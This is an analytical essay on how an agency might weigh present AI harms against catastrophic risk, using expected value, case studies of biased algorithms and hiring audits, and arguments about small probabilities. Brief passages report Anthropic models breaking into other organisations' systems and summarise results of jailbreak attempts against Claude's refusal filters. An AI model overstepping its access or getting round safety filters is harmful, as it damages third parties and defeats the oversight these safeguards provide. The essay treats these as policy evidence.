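*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to think of more scenarios, based on a method from terrorism insurance. The US government sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and asks how much they would lose. One story described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, including the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind. With those details, an insurer can look up which customers are downwind.

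For AI, the procedure would work like this:

1. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, ideally including a point at which someone could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The organisers multiply the frequency by the damage, then add the result to the figures for earlier stories and for events that have already happened.
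4. They publish the story and the estimates, and the team writes another story.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is sensible because someone who has spent a month writing a vivid story about the end of the world may be a poor judge of how likely it is. An underwriter can read the story sceptically and give it a very low probability.

The main weakness is that a scenario nobody writes is in effect given a probability of zero. Suppose an agency's writers produce three separate stories in which AI kills 800 million people, and the underwriters' probabilities for them add up to 0.4 percent. Programme B would then prevent 320 deaths in expectation. If the writers think of a fourth such story and the underwriters give it 0.2 percent, B's figure rises to 480, even though AI has not become more dangerous.

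Carpenter and colleagues recognise this gap, and warn that people who have done the exercise may become overconfident about whatever they haven't imagined. They also assume in their mathematical model that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero. That is doubtful, because the underwriters may all share a bias, and there are no real catastrophes to correct it against. The agency could add an allowance for unwritten scenarios, but its size would be the sort of guess that Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

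Even so, writing out the steps shows that catastrophic scenarios can combine documented and speculative steps, so an agency has to judge the evidence for each step separately. El Louadi's ranking mistakenly labels the whole scenario of a misaligned superintelligence "speculative". No superintelligence has acted against people, but Anthropic and OpenAI have now recorded less capable systems doing harmful things that nobody wanted.

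## Checking whether the remedy works

The case for putting documented harms first assumes that firmer evidence of a harm makes the harm more tractable. That assumption mixes up three kinds of evidence:

1. Evidence that the harm exists.
2. Evidence of what causes it.
3. Evidence that a particular action reduces it.

We can judge how tractable a harm is only from evidence that an action reduces it. There is plenty of other evidence about the wrongful arrests that followed face recognition matches. The police department in the Kentucky lawsuit reportedly already had the obvious remedy, a written rule against relying on a match. To learn whether these rules prevent wrongful arrests, somebody would have to compare police forces with and without them.

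Still, people who know what causes a harm have a better idea of what to try, and sometimes the first thing they try works.

### Repairing a health-care algorithm

The premise holds up well in a case from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). US health systems were using commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex conditions. The software gave each patient a risk score. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

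The cause was a single design choice to use future costs as a stand-in for future health needs. The developers wanted to predict who would need care, but health records contain no variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. Black patients often have worse access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the software scored them as if they were healthier.

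The researchers could therefore fix the faulty part by retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to HealthExec. They measured bias by counting how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. When the software's developer repeated the original analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients, it found 48,772 of these extra conditions, Becker's Hospital Review reported. An 84 percent reduction would leave about 7,800 of them.

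The researchers also simulated removing the bias by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The increase measures how large the problem was rather than the effect of the repair, since the retrained algorithm might not have closed the whole gap.

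The 84 percent figure shows that the scores became fairer, but not that anyone's health improved. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that these programmes have limited capacity, so a better score moves help from one patient to another. The gain is the difference between what the help does for the sicker patient and what it would have done for the healthier one. That difference is probably positive, but the study's measure of bias can't show how large it is.

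Hospitals also have to install the repair. The researchers offered to help developers remove the bias for free. More than four years later, Obermeyer wrote in his testimony that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", although he told the senators it was unclear whether this particular one was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. If a repair removes 84 percent of the bias in each health system that installs it, but only a quarter of systems do, it removes 21 percent overall.

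Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the developer, called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. If Optum is right, the biased scores did less damage than they seem to have, and fixing them would also do less good.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

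The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might break others. The idea is that bad results will put off applicants and embarrass employers into choosing fairer software, which can only happen if people see the results.

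Few people can check whether employers comply with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law, because it applies only when software replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two firms with identical software can have different duties if one gives the score less weight. An employer with no published audit may not use such software at all, or may have paid for an audit and withheld it because it disliked the result.

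Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for each violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might help the people suing.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8. The 13 distinct reports in that study contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so a report could easily have one low ratio among many acceptable ones.

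Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated what each group's ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28 percent would be below 0.8. Some audits didn't use real applicants. In at least one, the scores came from a random number generator, so the results don't show how the software treats anyone.

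City officials missed many of these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency.

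Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't know whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it. The law may still have had an effect. For example, some employers may have quietly dropped biased software instead of publishing an embarrassing audit.

Enforcement may be improving. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. But even a properly enforced audit can miss bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women were 51.5 percent of registered jobseekers and 49.8 percent of those hired. An audit that compared only these totals would find no significant gap. The researchers followed applicants through each stage and found five disparities,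 including an impact ratio of 0.758 for shortlisting to full-time jobs.

In the health-care case, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the part of the software that caused the bias, then measured the bias again. Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish numbers, and relies on applicants' reactions and employers' embarrassment to bring about any further change.

### Removing sexualised deepfakes

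Of the five widespread harms, sexualised deepfakes had the strongest evidence, both that they happen and that AI causes them. If the premise were right, they should also have the best-tested remedy.

The main US remedy is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement (FTC, 2026). A platform that fails to comply can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

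The FTC said in May that it was monitoring platforms and investigating violations, and it opened a website for complaints. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged victims to use the site. These are signs of enforcement effort, but they don't show that platforms remove images faster than before or that fewer people suffer.

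The remedy is also limited because it starts only after someone finds the image and asks for its removal. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for Grok, the chatbot would have produced more than 500,000 sexualised images in 48 hours, and victims would have had to find them one by one. The threat of penalties might still persuade companies to stop their software from making such images, which could be the law's largest effect.

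The number of complaints will be a poor measure of success. It could rise because platforms ignore requests, or because more victims have heard of the website. Removal times would be more informative, especially alongside a count of lawful images removed by mistake. To find out whether the law reduces the harm itself, researchers could repeat victim surveys in countries with and without such laws.

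### Safeguards against catastrophe

Programme B might pay for safety testing, better security or safeguards on released models. Researchers have measured something about each, but much less than the programme needs.

Safety testing can reveal dangerous behaviour before release, but it can also miss it, as Anthropic's tests did before its models broke into other organisations' systems. An agency that funds more testing assumes that the tests will cover the failure that matters and that the developer will act on a bad result.

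**Security** means keeping thieves away from a model and keeping the model inside its test environment. The configuration mistake behind the Anthropic incidents is a documented failure that better security could have prevented. Any estimate of how much security spending would reduce the chance of mass death is an assumption.

**Release safeguards** include filters that block requests for help with weapons. In a test that Anthropic published in early 2025, 86 percent of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round Claude's refusals succeeded without an extra filter, and 4.4 percent succeeded with one. But when Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the filter, four people completed all eight levels of the challenge. The test also doesn't show what a determined attacker would do after a refusal, such as switching to a model without the filter. Active Site's laboratory trial with beginners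 couldn't show this either, because its researchers had switched the safety filters off.

The experts in the Delphi study believed that safeguards would help. Saeri and colleagues report that without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, broadly defined, within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five had more than a 10 percent chance. Both numbers are the experts' judgements about the future, not measurements. Counting risks above a threshold can also exaggerate the change, because a risk that falls from 10.1 to 9.9 percent is no longer counted.

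### Judging a remedy for a rare event

Nobody can test Programme B by counting the catastrophes it prevents. Suppose a researcher could run history many times, with B in half of the runs and without it in the other half. To have even a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researcher would need about this many runs in each half:

n = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

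Here p is the probability of catastrophe without B, 0.01, and d is the amount by which B lowers it, 0.000001. The answer is about 76 billion runs. Even if B halved the probability, the researcher would need two or three thousand runs with B and as many without it, but can observe only one history.

A period without disasters doesn't show that a safeguard works either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. But a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every launch would still have a 39 percent chance of surviving nine in a row.

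An agency therefore has to judge B by intermediate outcomes, which are measurable events on the way to a catastrophe. In the previous section's invented pandemic scenario, for example, a group that seriously tried had a 10 percent chance of making and releasing a working pathogen. Suppose B pays for a filter that cuts this chance to 5 percent.

If every such group used a model with the filter, the probability of the pandemic scenario would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, and the total probability of catastrophe would fall from 1 to 0.9 percent. That is 1,000 times the effect assumed for B. But most groups might use other models or find a way round the filter. If the filter affected only one group in a thousand, the total would fall to 0.9999 percent, a reduction of one ten-thousandth, the same as assumed for B.

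Researchers could test the halving by giving some beginners a filtered model and others an unfiltered one, and having both groups work with a harmless virus. The one-in-a-thousand figure is much harder to test because it depends on what a few unknown people would do years from now. B would do twice as much good if the true figure is two in a thousand, but none if every group can find another model.

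Intermediate outcomes can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed them, but a large trial later found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. An AI safeguard could fail in a similar way if passing a test made a company confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

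### What feedback is worth

So firm evidence of a harm doesn't guarantee a remedy that works. But someone who wants to put present harms first can accept this and make a better argument. Present harms keep happening, so as long as someone is counting them, people can find out that the first remedy has failed and try another.

In the running example, Programme A prevents 1,000 deaths if its remedy works. If the remedy has only an even chance of working, A prevents 500 deaths in expectation, fewer than B's 800 when the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent.

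Now suppose the agency checks each remedy after two years and replaces it if it has failed. Each replacement also has an even chance of working, and the budget covers the changes. On average, one remedy will fail before one works. A working remedy would prevent 40 deaths a year, so each two-year failure means 80 deaths not prevented. A is therefore expected to prevent about 920 deaths instead of 500, which puts it back ahead of B at 1 percent.

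The agency could probably tell whether the remedy was working. There would be about 320 deaths in two years with the remedy, compared with about 400 without it. Chance alone would typically shift that difference of about 80 by about 27. But the count could mislead if use of the AI system was growing quickly, as use of driverless cars did, so the agency would need a comparison group, or at least a measure of use.

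B's figures are uncertain in a different way, because nobody has tested its assumed effect. If the true effect is anywhere from zero to double the assumed one, the ranges are wide:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A, one remedy with an even chance of working | 0 | 500 in expectation | 1,000 |
| Programme B, catastrophe at 1 percent | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Programme B, catastrophe at 5 percent | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

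A wide range doesn't by itself lower B's expected value. If the effect is as likely to exceed the assumed figure as to fall short of it by the same amount, the average stays at 800 or 4,000. An agency should mark B down only if it has reason to think the assumed figure is too high. It may well have one, since the people who propose a programme usually choose the figure. If B had an even chance of doing nothing and otherwise worked as assumed, it would prevent 400 deaths in expectation at 1 percent and 2,000 at 5 percent. The range also leaves out the possibility that B makes a catastrophe more likely.

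The feedback argument is good, but it favours harms that people can measure, and many present harms are hard to measure. Three years after Local Law 144 took effect, the city still had no count of discriminatory rejections from which to judge whether to keep the law. Casper and colleagues warn that policy based only on existing evidence neglects problems that are difficult to study. They note that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler biases remain. An agency that funded only remedies with quick feedback would probably deal with the open hostility and miss the subtler biases.

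Work on preventing catastrophe gets some feedback too. For example, Anthropic tested its new monitors on the behaviour behind the break-ins. Programme B could test its filter every year and replace it if beginners got past it. But those tests wouldn't show how many dangerous groups would use another model instead, so the agency could be wrong about that for all 25 years without finding out.

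## Comparing the two by expected value

So far the agency has picked a probability of catastrophe and then compared the programmes. If its staff can't agree on a probability, they can instead calculate how high it would have to be for Programme B to prevent as many deaths as Programme A.

### The break-even probability

The *break-even probability* is the probability of catastrophe at which two uses of the same budget do equal expected good. For these programmes it is:

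break-even probability = deaths A prevents ÷ (deaths in the catastrophe × B's proportional reduction)

The figure in brackets is 800 million × 0.0001, or 80,000. If A prevents 1,000 deaths, the break-even probability is 1.25 percent. If A's remedy has an even chance of working, A prevents 500 deaths in expectation, and the break-even probability drops to 0.625 percent.

Some disagreements about the chance of catastrophe therefore don't affect the choice. A person who puts it at 2 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent should both choose B. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.73 percent by 2050 favours A if A's remedy is certain to work, and B if that remedy has only an even chance of working.

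If 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely, the average is 3 percent, and B prevents an expected 2,400 deaths, more than A. A would prevent 200 more deaths than B if the true figure is 1 percent, but 3,000 fewer if it is 5 percent. B therefore has the higher expected value as long as the 5 percent figure has more than a one in sixteen chance of being right.

That average assumes B works equally well in both cases, which may not be true. Safeguards designed for today's systems could fail sooner under the rapid progress behind the 5 percent figure. If B were only a tenth as effective under rapid progress, it would prevent 400 deaths in that case and 800 in the slow case. The average would be 600, and A would have the higher expected value.

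B's effect matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, because the calculation multiplies one by the other:

| B lowers the probability of catastrophe by | Break-even if A prevents 1,000 deaths | Break-even if A prevents 500 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of its value | 0.125 percent | 0.0625 percent |
| One ten-thousandth | 1.25 percent | 0.625 percent |
| One hundred-thousandth | 12.5 percent | 6.25 percent |

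Forecasters have spent months arguing about the probability of catastrophe, but nobody has measured B's effect at all.

### How much should a country spend?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied expected value to a country's budget. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In response, the United States reduced economic activity and gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but he thinks the risk from AI may be at least as large.

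To find a better answer, he used the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. US agencies put it at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones's rough calculation multiplies three numbers:

- **Effectiveness of spending: 0.01.** If everyone spends 1 percent more on reducing the risk, the risk falls by 0.01 percent of its value.
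- **Risk: 1 percent.** This is the chance that AI causes human extinction over the next two decades.
- **Value of life: 180.** The $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. When safety spending is roughly that share of GDP, another dollar spent on safety is worth the same as another dollar of consumption.

Different inputs can give the same answer. In slides from July 2025, Jones lowered the risk tenfold, to 0.1 percent, and raised the effectiveness of spending tenfold, to 0.1, and again got 1.8 percent.

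Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The catastrophe, if it happens, comes after ten years. Under these assumptions, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent.

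Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, such as a risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. He says in an article by Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In the remaining third of the runs, the best amount was zero. These runs mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones gives a rough test for such cases, which multiplies three things:

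1. The share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline).
2. The number of years of spending (10).
3. What people would pay to remove all of the avoidable risk, in years of GDP (0.6).

A country should spend nothing if the product is below 1. The product is 3 in the baseline, but it would be 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective.

This test seems to contain a mistake, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. It multiplies by 10 because ten years of spending buy about ten times as much safety as one year. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much, and the model appears to leave that out. Without the 10, the baseline product is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero.

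A calculation in dollars supports the same conclusion. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000.

If this criticism is right, the 8.1 percent average is also much too high. With Jones's other baseline values, spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4 percent. The spending implied by the rough calculation would fall to 0.18 percent of GDP a year over ten years, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States. Jones may well be right that the country spends too little, but that depends on whether the first few billion dollars do as much good as the rough calculation assumes.

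Jones assumes rather than measures how well the spending works. His simulations treat every effectiveness from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely, and he ends his slides by asking what evidence there is on effectiveness. The philosopher Petra Kosonen supposes that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction from AI by 1 percent of its value, according to *Summary*, an online digest of her work, which describes her estimate as conservative. In Jones's baseline, the same cut would cost about $900 billion. These two assumptions differ by a factor of about 900, while the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of about seven on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

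Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used a separate model and also concluded that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They found that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a lot to avoid extinction, even if the risk were low. But this willingness to pay doesn't show that the spending would reduce the risk.

### Leaving out future generations

So far the running example has not counted the people who would never live if a catastrophe ended in extinction. Adding them can easily change the result. Suppose one in a hundred of B's catastrophes ended in extinction, and that each extinction prevented 100 billion people from living. The average loss per catastrophe would rise from 800 million lives to 1.8 billion. At a 1 percent probability, B would then save 1,800 lives in expectation instead of 800, which is more than A. With a trillion future people,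 B would save 10,800.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments can't rely on this argument. Many voters don't believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need the argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

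They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. A package of preventive measures costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The package therefore prevents about 181,500 American deaths in expectation.
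3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so they discount it by 7 percent a year for ten years. That leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if the government counts only them.

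Shulman and Thornley choose cautious values for the price of a life and the discount rate, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in catastrophe risk is their own judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to understand, but it isn't evidence for it. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the package would cost more than it was worth.

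The package also contains little spending on AI. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion, of which around $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They can defend the pandemic measures without a speculative forecast, because a pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 has occurred about once a century. AI has no similar record, but the pandemic measures could be enough for the whole package to pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI measures did nothing.

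Counting only American deaths raises the break-even probability in the running example from 1.25 percent to about 30 percent. This assumes that all the deaths A prevents are in the United States, and that Americans make up the same share of the victims of B's catastrophe as they do of the world's population, so the catastrophe would kill about 33 million Americans. A national agency that counts only its own citizens should therefore choose A under either forecast. Shulman and Thornley's package passes on American deaths alone because they assume it removes about a twentieth of the risk, more than 500 times B's effect.

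### Is this Pascal's wager?

The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on the existence of God because the possible reward is infinite. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that paying has the higher expected value. Critics of spending to prevent AI catastrophe say the argument for it relies on the same trick, using a huge number to make up for a negligible probability.

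This objection can refer to two different probabilities. The probability of catastrophe in the running example is 1 to 5 percent, which is not negligible. The probability that B prevents the catastrophe is 10,000 times smaller, at one to five in a million. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) separates the claim that catastrophes are too unlikely to matter from the claim that a single contribution is too unlikely to make a difference. Only the second claim is a serious objection to B.

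In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Someone who always maximises expected value could accept one long shot after another and almost certainly end up poor and close to death. Monton's argument concerns the chance that a choice pays off, so the relevant figure for this agency is one to five in a million.

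Whether that is small enough to ignore depends on the threshold. Kosonen reports three proposals:

| Who proposed it | Ignore probabilities below | 1 to 5 percent chance of catastrophe | 1 to 5 in a million chance that B prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th century | 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored |
| Condorcet, 18th century | 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts |

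Buffon set his threshold at the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. Monton's threshold is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. B's chance of success is about two billion times as high as Monton's threshold, so an agency could accept his argument and still fund B.

A threshold as high as Buffon's would rule out a lot of sensible behaviour. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of airline pilots, who train for engine failures even though these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. The threshold would also weaken the case for Programme A if people applied it to their own risk. If the programme's 200 deaths a year were spread over 200 million people, each person's annual chance of dying would be one in a million, so everyone could ignore the harm even though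 it was certain to kill someone.

The comparison with pilots has a weakness, though. Airlines know how often engines fail from records of millions of flights, whereas B's one in a million comes from multiplying a disputed forecast by an assumption. A commenter on the same essay suggests that a gamble is like Pascal's when its probability is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* likewise argues that there are sometimes good reasons to round extremely small probabilities down to zero.

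This is a better objection to B than the one about the size of the number, but it supports a lower estimate of B's effect more than an estimate of exactly zero.

Ignoring small contributions can also be disastrous when many people do it. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. Similarly, 1,000 independent programmes like B would remove nearly a tenth of the risk. At a 1 percent probability of catastrophe, they would have about a one in 1,000 chance of preventing it, which is above even Buffon's threshold.

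A commenter on the digest of Kosonen's work objects that a person who cares only about results should look at the options they actually have. The agency can fund one programme, not 1,000, and its choice may have no influence on what other agencies do. This is a fair objection to using the collective probability, but it also counts against thresholds, because an agency that maximises expected value would fund its share of the asteroid defence without having to consider what group it belongs to.

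*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends a much stronger claim than a supporter of B needs. It holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better than the sure benefit. Like Monton, Wilkinson is concerned with the chance that a choice pays off. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life from malaria or fund research with a minuscule chance of eventually creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but argues that every way of avoiding this conclusion is worse.

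One of his arguments uses a chain of small trades. Suppose someone is certain to save 1,000 people, but can accept a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 instead. Most people would probably take it. Suppose the trades then continue, each multiplying the number of lives by ten and reducing the chance to 99 percent of what it was. After about 1,375 trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million. A person who rejects that final gamble has to refuse one of the trades along the way, even though each offers ten times as many lives for a barely noticeable drop in the chance of success.

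Wilkinson also argues that people who reject his view may have to let remote events affect their choices. For example, some theories avoid extreme gambles by giving each additional happy life less value as the total grows. On such a theory, the value of saving people today could depend on how many happy Egyptians there were 4,000 years ago, which seems irrelevant to a budget decision.

Accepting Wilkinson's view has consequences that are just as strange. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that any chance of an infinitely good outcome would then beat any certain finite benefit. Nobody can be certain that such an outcome is impossible, so the agency would have to reject both A and B and spend its budget on whatever was most likely to produce one.

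## Deciding who must prove what

Before anyone can call the evidence for an AI catastrophe insufficient, someone has to decide how much would be enough. A critic of Programme B can correctly say that nobody has proved AI will cause a catastrophe, and a supporter can correctly reply that nobody has proved it won't, but neither point helps the agency.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Someone deciding whether to act against a possible danger can make two mistakes. A *false alarm* is acting when there was no danger, and a *miss* is failing to act when there was. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss.

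1. If the person acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × F.
2. If the person does nothing, it is p × M.
3. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.
4. Rearranging this gives the threshold: act when p is greater than F/(F + M).

The threshold is 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50 percent if the two are equally bad.

Institutions already set their standards in roughly this way. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms with criminal courts. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court would rather let some guilty people go than convict an innocent one. Parisi and Luppi (2018), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, define the criminal standard of proof as the one that minimises the expected harm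 to society from false convictions and false acquittals. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for convicting is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 percent.

A low threshold produces mostly false alarms, even when applied correctly. Suppose a government faces 100 unrelated dangers, each with a 2 percent chance of being real, and the costs are again 1 and 99. It should act against all of them, because ignoring them would cost about 198, while acting would produce about 98 false alarms at a total cost of 98. The public would see 98 wasted precautions and might well conclude that officials panic too easily.

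The loss from a miss is only the damage that acting would have avoided. In the running example, funding B when no catastrophe is coming loses the 1,000 lives that A would have saved. If a catastrophe is coming, B prevents 80,000 deaths in expectation, so choosing A means a net loss of 79,000 lives. The threshold is 1,000/(1,000 + 79,000), or 1.25 percent, the same as the break-even probability. Someone who counted all 800 million deaths as the loss from a miss would get a threshold of about one in 800,000 and would fund B on almost any evidence.

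The threshold sets how strong the case for acting must be, while the *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73 percent and the AI experts put it at 5 percent, so the threshold of 1.25 percent falls between the two forecasts. B's supporters can't prove that the probability is above the threshold and A's supporters can't prove that it is below, so whichever side has the burden loses. An agency can avoid this problem by averaging the forecasts. A legislature may find that harder, because it has to justify its decision to people who reject one of the forecasts.

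Putting the burden of proof on one side can also distort the estimate. Joe Carlsmith's calculation, for example, lists the steps that lead to a catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities. Someone with no strong views might give each of four such steps 65 percent and get an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. The same person could instead list four things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each 65 percent, and get an 18 percent chance of survival. A paper by Cappelen and colleagues starts from survival in this way, and the philosopher Dung says this reversal shows that neither side alone bears the burden of proof.

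### *Nature* and the low bar

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price took no side on whether the warnings were correct, but he thought the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss warnings from leading researchers such as Stuart Russell with enough certainty. If ignoring a correct warning is 99 times as bad as heeding a false one, an editor who was 98 percent sure that Russell was wrong should still have taken his warning seriously.

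Price compares AI with commercial aviation. About 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year work out to roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

The limit has no clear meaning for AI, which has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If it were set per period of time instead, one in 10 million per century would be 100 times as strict as one in 10 million per year. The aviation figure depends on what people would give up for more safety as well as how bad an accident would be. Airlines could prevent some accidents by cancelling more flights, but passengers want to travel.

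Price leaves out the cost of precaution in the case of AI. Suppose a precaution would certainly save all eight billion people if the danger were real. A threshold of one in 10 million would then be right if the precaution cost $8 billion, the value of 800 lives at $10 million each. That would pay for a lot of research, but a long halt to AI development could cost far more.

The omission is easy to overlook because Price's main example involves a precaution with little downside. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers recommended a delay because cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. A false alarm would have postponed the launch, while ignoring the warning killed seven people, so the engineers should have needed very little proof.

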